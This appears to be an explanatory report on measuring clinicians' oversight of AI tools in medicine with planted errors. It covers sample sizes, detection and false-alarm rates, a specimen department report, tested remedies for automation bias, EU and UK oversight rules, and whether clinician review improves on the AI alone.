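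Recruiting more clinicians is usually better than giving each one more errors. With an r of 0.1, 40 clinicians who review five errors each provide the equivalent of 143 independent observations, compared with 105 from 20 clinicians who review ten each. At the same r, 20 clinicians can never provide more than the equivalent of 200, even if each reviews thousands of errors.

### Answers to the same error

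Answers to the same test item also resemble one another, because some errors are easy for almost everyone and others are hard. If all 20 clinicians see the same ten errors, the hospital learns a lot about those ten but much less about errors in general, and testing more clinicians on the same errors doesn't solve this.

In the pediatric discharge trial, clinicians removed 82% of unsupported statements but corrected only 27% of wrongly expanded abbreviations. That gap alone would give an r of 0.3 between answers to the same error, three times the figure assumed for clinicians. The two sources of resemblance can be combined in one formula:

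1/N = c/k + i/q + (1 − c − i)/n

Here N is the equivalent number of independent observations, n is the number of reviews, k is the number of clinicians and q is the number of different errors. The shares of variation from clinicians and from errors are c and i. With c = 0.1 and i = 0.3, N for 200 reviews by 20 clinicians can vary widely depending on q.

| Errors used | Clinicians who see each error | Equivalent independent observations |
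|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 26 |
| 50 | 4 | 71 |
| 200 | 1 | 105 |

The figure of 105 therefore holds only if nearly every planted error is different. Writing and checking 200 errors is a lot of work, so 50 may be a reasonable compromise. Biro's experiment used four. The clinical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each one, so the four were about equally hard. But four errors are too few to show how much errors vary in difficulty in general.

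When several clinicians review the same errors and the hospital wants a result that applies to other clinicians and other errors, it needs a statistical model with a separate term for each:

log-odds of catching the error = overall level + clinician's effect + error's effect

The model estimates how much clinicians differ in skill and how much errors differ in difficulty, and widens the interval to account for both. According to *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, traditional methods, which allow for only one of the two, can seriously bias the result. The lung pathology trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) grouped answers by pathologist, or by each pairing of pathologist and case. Neither grouping accounts for some cases being hard for every pathologist.

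A simpler analysis is enough if the hospital wants to draw a narrower conclusion. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) distinguishes results that generalize to other readers and other cases from results limited to the study's own readers or its own cases. A hospital that cares about ten particular dosing errors can treat those ten as fixed, without allowing for how other errors might differ. But it can't present the result as the rate at which its clinicians catch errors of all kinds.

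Hillis and Schartz also show that more cases can't always make up for too few readers. They calculated how large a study would need to be to compare two kinds of heart-and-chest scan and draw conclusions about radiologists and patients in general. Six radiologists would each need to read 170 cases and five would need 213, but with three radiologists even 2,000 cases would not be enough. They recommend at least four readers, and preferably more.

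Even 20 clinicians is a small number for these models. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, grouped answers by clinician and corrected for having only 20 residents. It found that training level had a large effect but states that larger studies need to confirm this.

### Detecting a change

A hospital may want to know whether checking gets worse after the first few months, or better after a change to the screen. Both estimates are then uncertain, so the test has to be larger than one that measures D once. The number of independent observations needed in each period is approximately

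n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [D₁(1 − D₁) + D₂(1 − D₂)] / (D₁ − D₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. Detecting a fall from 60% to 40% requires 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 observations in each period, and detecting a fall from 60% to 50% requires about 385. With only 20 independent observations per period, the hospital would detect even the larger fall only about one time in four.

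If each clinician reviews ten errors and r is 0.1, getting the equivalent of 95 independent observations takes about 180 planted errors per period. This figure is somewhat high if the same clinicians take part in both periods, because lasting differences between them affect both results and largely cancel out when the two are compared.

Without planted errors, auditors would have to recheck nearly 4,200 suggestions in each period to find 95 errors at the rate in the lung pathology trial, where the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Researchers often avoid this by making errors much more common than in practice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) gave clinicians six cases with AI input, including three that the AI got wrong, to have enough statistical power to study how clinicians respond to errors. This reduces the number of cases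 needed, but when half the advice is wrong, clinicians may check more carefully than they do at work.

### Reporting on a person, a team or a tool

In live work, scoring individuals is slow if planted errors are kept rare. If a physician receives 50 suggestions a day and 1% contain a planted error, she sees one planted error every two working days. Seeing 100 would take 200 working days, most of a year. If she caught 50 of them, the 95% confidence interval for her detection rate would still run from about 40% to 60%, and both the software and her habits might have changed in the meantime.

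Ranking physicians is no quicker. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability rises with the length of a test, reaching 0.8 would take 36 planted errors per physician (72 working days) if r is 0.1, and 196 (392 working days) if r is 0.02. A low r makes the department's average more precise, but it also means that physicians differ little, so it takes longer to tell them apart.

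After a month of such testing, a physician will have seen about ten planted errors. If she caught three, her detected-error rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The hospital can tell her which errors she missed, and she may find that useful, but it shouldn't give her a score.

D is better measured for a team. A department of 20 such physicians would see ten planted errors a day, or 200 in 20 working days, enough to estimate its D to within about ten percentage points. The department could then report, for example, that it catches between a third and just over half of planted errors. This would not be enough data to rank departments, since distinguishing a D of 50% from one of 40% would take about 385 independent observations in each department.

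The detected-error rate, D, also depends on who uses the tool and under what conditions, so a test in one department, however large, gives little information about others. A vendor that wants to publish a single rate for a tool would need data from several departments, and the analysis would have to treat each department as a group, just as it does each clinician. Hillis and Schartz advise using at least four readers, which suggests a minimum of four departments, and even that would give only a rough answer.

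### Setting a threshold

Statistics can show how precisely a hospital knows D, but not how high D has to be. That depends on how often the tool is wrong, how dangerous its errors are, and how much harm the hospital will tolerate. If h is the chance that an accepted error harms the patient, then

patients harmed = number of suggestions × e × (1 − D) × h

Suppose 0.5% of drafts contain a serious dosing error, and each error that gets through has a 5% chance of harming someone. Without checking, 10,000 drafts would harm 2.5 patients on average. If the hospital will tolerate no more than one, clinicians may miss at most 40% of these errors, so D has to be at least 60%. If 1% of drafts contained such errors, the minimum would be 80%. At 0.2%, the hospital would meet its limit without checking.

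A single threshold for all tools would therefore be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Even for one tool, the threshold for wrong doses should be higher than the one for misspelled street names. The calculation also relies on h, which is usually a guess. If h were 10% instead of 5%, the threshold in the first example would rise from 60% to 80%. Hospitals should publish their assumptions so that others can dispute them.

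They should also compare the threshold with the interval, not only with the estimate. If the threshold is 60% and a department scores 65% on a test equivalent to 105 independent observations, the interval runs from 56% to 74%, so the department may still be below the threshold. It would need to score about 70% to show that it had passed. The hospital also has to set a limit on F, because a department could pass any threshold for D by rejecting every suggestion.

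Once a threshold is public, the people who run the test have a reason to make it easier. Suppose clinicians catch 90% of gross overdoses and 10% of omissions. D is then 50% if half the planted errors are overdoses and 80% if seven eighths are, even though the clinicians check no better. Easy errors also make it harder to tell people apart, as Hofer and Schwaninger found with airport screeners.

A department can also pass by luck if it repeats the test enough times. Suppose the pass mark is 60% and the test has 20 independent errors. A department whose true detection rate is 50% has about a 25% chance of passing on one attempt and a 58% chance of passing at least once in three.

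A hospital can guard against both by fixing the mix of errors in advance from an audit of the tool, having someone outside the department choose the items, and publishing the result of every test. It should also report D for each type of error, because a good score on wrong doses could hide a poor one on omissions. These results will be less precise than the total, so the plan should include enough errors of each type that could cause serious harm to measure D for that type.

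### A specimen report

The report below is for an invented department of 20 physicians, tested during live work over 20 working days. Every planted error was different, and the intervals for D and F assume an r of 0.1. The agreement rate, A, covers every ordinary draft, so it needs no interval when it describes only that month. The number of wrong drafts accepted is much less certain than D, mainly because the audit found only ten errors. To improve that estimate, the hospital should enlarge the audit before planting more errors.

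| Measure | Result | 95% interval | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and task | 3–28 August 2026, AI-drafted replies to patients | – | 20 physicians, one software version |
| Agreement rate (A) | 98.1% | Complete count | 19,232 of 19,600 ordinary drafts, all opened |
| AI error rate (e) | 2.0% | 1.0% to 3.6% | 10 wrong drafts in an audit of 500 |
| Detected-error rate (D), all types | 45% | 35% to 55% | 90 of 200 seeded errors |
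| D for wrong doses | 60% | 48% to 72% | 48 of 80 |
| D for omissions | 20% | 9% to 31% | 12 of 60 |
| D for unsupported statements | 50% | 36% to 64% | 30 of 60 |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 1% | 0% to 5% | 2 of 200 clean cases |
| Wrong drafts accepted per 10,000 | 110 | About 55 to 200, from the uncertainty in e alone | 10,000 × e × (1 − D) |
| Unaided benchmark | Not measured | – | – |

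## What to do with the results

Clinicians in the specimen report's department catch 60% of wrong doses but only 20% of omissions, so their managers need to know how to help them catch more. Researchers have tested several remedies by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. The gains have been modest, and one popular remedy failed.

### Remedies tested with wrong advice

One approach is to warn clinicians about particular suggestions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted a serious error in three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and each recommendation came with an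 accuracy rating and a colored traffic light, based on the average of three language models from different families.

Reviewers who didn't know each physician's group scored the warned group 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could therefore be anywhere from trivial to about as large as the 14-point loss that wrong advice caused in the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues. The score doesn't show whether the physicians rejected more wrong recommendations or simply more recommendations of every kind. The researchers would have to report the detected-error rate, D, and the false-alarm rate, F, to distinguish the two.

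The traffic light is also an AI output, and its warnings would be less reliable in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. Suppose it turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights are justified. If 3% are wrong, 1,000 recommendations produce 24 justified red lights and 97 unjustified ones. Physicians who learn that four in five red lights are false alarms may start to ignore them. The light would also miss six of the 30 errors, and physicians might check those less carefully because there was no warning.

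Another remedy is to have clinicians give their own answer before they see the AI's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation first, and half answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy in the study was 90% in the first ten trials, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and 0% in the last ten. In the last ten, the image on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

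Participants' average accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. The published standard deviations imply 95% intervals of about 78% to 85% and 51% to 66%. There were only two possible answers and every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58.3% is also the share of wrong recommendations that participants rejected. Guessing would have given 50%. After the experiment, without being asked, only six of the 48 participants said that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

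Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help, as participants who had answered first were right 52.1% of the time in the last block, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The change over the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but the 12.5-point gap in the last block has an interval of roughly −2 to 27 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that answering first is harmful, but it makes a large benefit in that situation unlikely.

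The participants who answered first kept their ability to classify heart sounds, since their initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout. But from the second block on, their final answers were less accurate than their initial ones, so the AI led them to change correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants came to doubt themselves sooner than they doubted the AI. That analysis was exploratory, the blocks always came in the same order, and participants had no other information about the patients.

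Other research supports answering first more strongly. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment deferred to it more, particularly when it came with a written explanation. Answering first may protect clinicians more when they have good reason to be confident in their answer, such as when they have just read the medication list, than when they are making a difficult judgment by ear. No experiment has tested this explanation. Recording first answers is still useful for measuring deference, and *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision for that purpose.

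A hospital could also try to hide wrong suggestions from clinicians. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. These patients may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of them, and each is treated differently. The clinicians first assessed three cases without AI. In the next six, one randomly chosen group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the software hid the wrong ones and showed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

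The results below cover conditions where the AI's prediction was wrong, and a few correct predictions that the researchers hid to make the software's choices imperfect. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% (47–75%) | 50% (36–65%) | 55% (40–69%) |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% (18–67%) | 55% (28–79%) | 41% (19–68%) |
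| Needed treatments missed | 31% (22–42%) | 41% (31–53%) | 42% (31–53%) |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all of the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so it is weak evidence that familiarity solves the problem.

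This was close to a best case for withholding predictions, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which ones to hide. Hospital software would have to rely on its own uncertainty estimates, so it would still show wrong predictions with high confidence scores.

Explaining the AI's reasoning has not solved the problem either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier study led by Jabbour, who also worked on the withholding experiment. Clinicians who saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI were right 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

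### Legal duties and regulators' advice

European and British law both provide for human oversight of important automated decisions, but neither sets a minimum detected-error rate. According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), the EU's AI Act classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and makes human oversight a condition of using it. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires hospitals and other organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

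These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists individually, such as triage of emergency patients, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which include many medical devices.

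British data-protection law restricts decisions that significantly affect a person if they are solely automated, meaning that no human was meaningfully involved. The restrictions are tighter when the decision uses health data. A clinical decision can fall under these rules if the clinician's approval is only a formality. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, warned in 2019 that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output.

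Under that warning, routine agreement alone doesn't make a decision solely automated, but the hospital needs more than a log of approvals to show that the review was genuine. The ICO suggests recording how often reviewers override the AI. It also mentions the option of "mystery shopping", which is much the same as planting errors. An organisation feeds the system misleading data to see whether reviewers object to the result.

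| Rule or advice | Status | When it applies to clinical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14: design the system so that people can oversee it | Duty on developers | From December 2027 or August 2028, if the system is high-risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 26: assign competent people with authority | Duty on hospitals | The same dates |
| UK limits on solely automated decisions | Duty on hospitals | Now, if the decision significantly affects the patient and human involvement isn't meaningful |
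| ICO's 2019 warning about routine agreement | The regulator's interpretation | Now, as a guide to what "meaningful" means |
| ICO's advice on override records and mystery shopping | Suggestions | Now, as ways to show that review is meaningful |
| ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 | Draft | Not binding, though it indicates the regulator's thinking |

Anyone who enforces these rules has to decide what counts as proof of oversight. In a 2025 paper on testing for compliance, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between simple checklists, which may not show whether oversight works, and empirical tests, which are expensive and have to be repeated in different settings. A hospital could truthfully tick every box for training, authority and an override button while its clinicians catch 10% of errors. But small hospitals might be unable to comply if regulators required a test with 200 planted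 errors for every tool in every department.

Checklists are adequate for finding arrangements that can't work, such as a message screen from which physicians can't reach the medication list. They are too weak for tools whose errors could kill or seriously injure someone. A hospital can plant errors voluntarily without waiting for regulators to settle the matter. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) advises any executive who reports human oversight as a control to do this, and to set thresholds at which the machine must defer.

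### Whether review improves on the AI alone

Much of the dispute about clinician review comes down to the values of D, F and the AI error rate, e. The comparison is simplest for decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a scan is normal. Catching an error then always produces the right answer, and rejecting a right suggestion always produces a wrong one. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions if

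e × D > (1 − e) × F

The left side is the share of all suggestions that clinicians correct, and the right side is the share they change from right to wrong. If 2% of suggestions are wrong and clinicians reject 1% of the right ones, they have to catch more than 49% of the errors for review to do more good than harm. The department in the specimen report has those values of e and F, but its D is 45%. If all its decisions had two possible answers, 10,000 suggestions would lead to 208 wrong decisions with review and 200 without it.

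Wrongly rejecting a suggestion does less harm with drafted messages, because a physician who rejects a good draft usually writes another good one. If a tenth of those rejections led to a wrong reply, the department would send about 120 wrong replies, compared with 200. The minimum D also depends on the relative harm of the two mistakes. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the minimum D for two-answer decisions falls from 49% to about 5%.

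The examples below are for 10,000 two-answer decisions in which both mistakes do equal harm. Each combination favors a different position in the dispute.

| e | D | F | Wrong decisions without review | Wrong decisions with review | Position favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 500 | 195 | Review can work |
| 5% | 10% | 0.2% | 500 | 469 | Review can't be relied on |
| 1% | 50% | 3% | 100 | 347 | Review can make results worse |

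Van de Sande and colleagues think low detection rates often result from clinicians lacking the knowledge, time, authority or means to intervene. The physicians in Biro's experiment were answering messages from strangers. Clinicians who already knew the case were much better at detecting invented statements, both in the pediatric trial and in Seoul.

The lung pathology trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* also supports this position. In 477 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations, pathologists changed a wrong diagnosis to a correct one. They seldom gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one, doing so in 12 (10%) of the 120 observations in which the AI was wrong. D wasn't necessarily 90%, though, because the pathologists may have got some of the other 108 wrong on their own.

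The main objection is that giving physicians the time and knowledge to check drafts is expensive. Hospitals buy drafting tools largely to save physicians' time, and a physician who compares every draft with the chart may save little. Giving physicians the authority to override a tool can also expose them to legal risk, because the hospital can't guarantee that a jury will approve of their decisions. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

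Toro-Tobon doubts that clinicians can carry the responsibility that regulators place on them. His position is strongest when errors look plausible, because the clinician then has to redo most of the work to find them. If she approves one, she is answerable for a software mistake that she had little chance of noticing. Neely calls an untested review step "a signature" and points out that the person who signs remains accountable.

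Individual clinicians also can't easily tell when a tool has deteriorated. Suppose a physician sees 50 suggestions a day and catches half the errors. If the tool's error rate triples from 2% to 6%, the number she catches rises from one every two days to three every two days, which she might attribute to chance. In a department of 20 such physicians, the daily total rises from 10 to 30, and anyone tracking it would notice the change at once. Schlicker and colleagues therefore propose that hospitals and developers share accountability and monitor the tools, for example by tracking shifts in how common a diagnosis is.

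This argument shows that review shouldn't be the only safeguard, not that it's useless. Once the AI became unreliable, the participants in the heart-sound experiment did worse than they would have unaided, but they still did better than the AI.

Khosla, Emanuel and co-authors argue that for some tasks, a physician's review may worsen the results of an AI that is more accurate than the physician. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of a JAMA article, raises the same possibility and advises clinicians assessing a tool to consider whether it will be used alone or with review. Medical Economics reports that such claims contradict the official positions of the American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians, which both want AI to support physicians rather than act alone.

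The heart-sound experiment offers some of the clearest evidence for their position. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, and participants who saw its recommendations were right 81.5% of the time. They must have rejected at least 9% of its right answers, and more if they also caught some of its mistakes. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although the two overlapped. In an analysis of 52 studies cited in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the human–AI teams beat both the human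 and the AI working separately.

Comparisons between AI and unaided physicians are less useful here. Medical Economics describes a Microsoft system that solved 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. More importantly, a system can be better than physicians on average and still make mistakes that a physician would catch. Whether review helps depends on those mistakes and on how many correct answers the physician wrongly changes while looking for them.

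Agarwal and colleagues also found that the radiologists performed better when they had contextual information, which the AI did not have. This is a reason to keep clinicians involved when they have information that the software lacks, such as the fact that a patient has stairs at home.

Removing review also carries a risk that can't be seen in average accuracy. If the heart-sound AI stayed at 90% accuracy, dropping the reviewers would raise accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. If it failed completely, dropping them would lower accuracy by 58 points. With those figures, and assuming every mistake does equal harm, review would reduce overall harm only if the AI failed completely more than about 13% of the time. Few hospitals would keep a tool that failed so often, but without reviewers they would need another way to detect a failure, which could otherwise continue for months.

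D and F differ so much between types of error that one hospital may find all three positions correct for different tasks. For plausible errors in drafted text, most evidence so far is closest to the second row of the table. A hospital that hasn't tested its clinicians on such errors has no good reason to assume they will catch most of them.

### Choices for a hospital with low detection

A hospital that finds low detection has four main options, which the specimen report can illustrate. If the tool's own errors occur in the same proportions as the planted ones, its 200 wrong drafts in every 10,000 consist of 80 wrong doses, 60 omissions and 60 unsupported statements. At the measured detection rates, clinicians accept 110 of these drafts: 32 wrong doses, 48 omissions and 30 unsupported statements. Omissions therefore make up about 44% of the errors that get through, although the tool makes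 more dosing errors than omissions.

Redesigning the review makes sense if comparable clinicians do well on the same cases without AI. To help physicians catch omissions, the hospital could have the screen list recent changes in the patient's chart next to the draft. A traffic light might also help, but it is hard to tell from the nudge trial how much.

Any redesign needs a new test with different errors of the same kinds and difficulty. The hospital would need about 80 independent observations before the change and 80 after it to detect an increase from 20% to 40% in the share of omissions caught. It should also measure F again, because a screen full of warnings can make physicians suspicious of good drafts. If the new screen raises D for omissions to 40% and leaves everything else unchanged, clinicians will accept 98 wrong drafts instead of 110. This reduction is small for a doubled detection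 rate, so the hospital may decide to combine the redesign with another change.

The hospital could also narrow the tool's use. If all the wrong doses occur in replies about medicines, it could stop the tool from drafting those replies, which would prevent 32 accepted errors per 10,000 messages. Physicians would then write the replies themselves and make some mistakes of their own, so the hospital needs an unaided benchmark to know whether patients would be safer. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for radiology in an earlier version of their paper: unless radiologists could learn to use the predictions better, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to both.

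The limits may have to depend on who operates the tool as well as the type of case. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% across operators because they gave it different images to interpret. Restricting such a tool to trained operators would lower e without changing the software or the review.

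The withholding experiment suggests that it may be safer to remove the tool from a whole category of work than to withhold its predictions for part of a case. Clinicians missed more treatments when they saw predictions for some conditions but not others. It is uncertain whether they would have done better with no predictions at all for those patients, because the only cases without AI came at the start of the survey, before anyone had seen the tool.

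If the errors are hard for any one clinician to catch, the hospital can add a second, independent check. A pharmacist could work out the dose from the medication list before seeing the draft, or separate software could compare every dose in the draft with the current prescription. The second checker should not see the first checker's approval, because knowing about it may make the draft look safer than it is.

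Two reviews catch fewer errors than their average detection rates suggest if both miss the same kinds. Suppose the department adds a second reviewer with the same detection rates as its physicians. The average D of 45% implies that 61 of the 200 errors would pass both reviews. Calculating each error type separately gives 66, of which 38 are omissions. A second reviewer who is good at finding omissions would help more than one who is better overall but has the same weakness. The second review would also raise false alarms from 1% of good drafts to about 2% and double the number of reviews the hospital pays for.

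Finally, the hospital can stop counting the review as a safeguard. It then needs other safeguards, such as a more accurate tool, regular audits or fixed limits on what the software can do. Hindustan Times gives the example of UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits in advance, and the system can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help.

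The hospital could still keep its reviewers under this option. Physicians may improve the tone of a message or add something that only they know, and European and British rules may require their involvement anyway. But in its risk assessment, the hospital would assume that they catch no errors. For the specimen department, it would assume that all 200 wrong drafts in every 10,000 reach patients, and it would have to decide whether it could accept that number. If it couldn't, it would have to make the tool safer or withdraw it.
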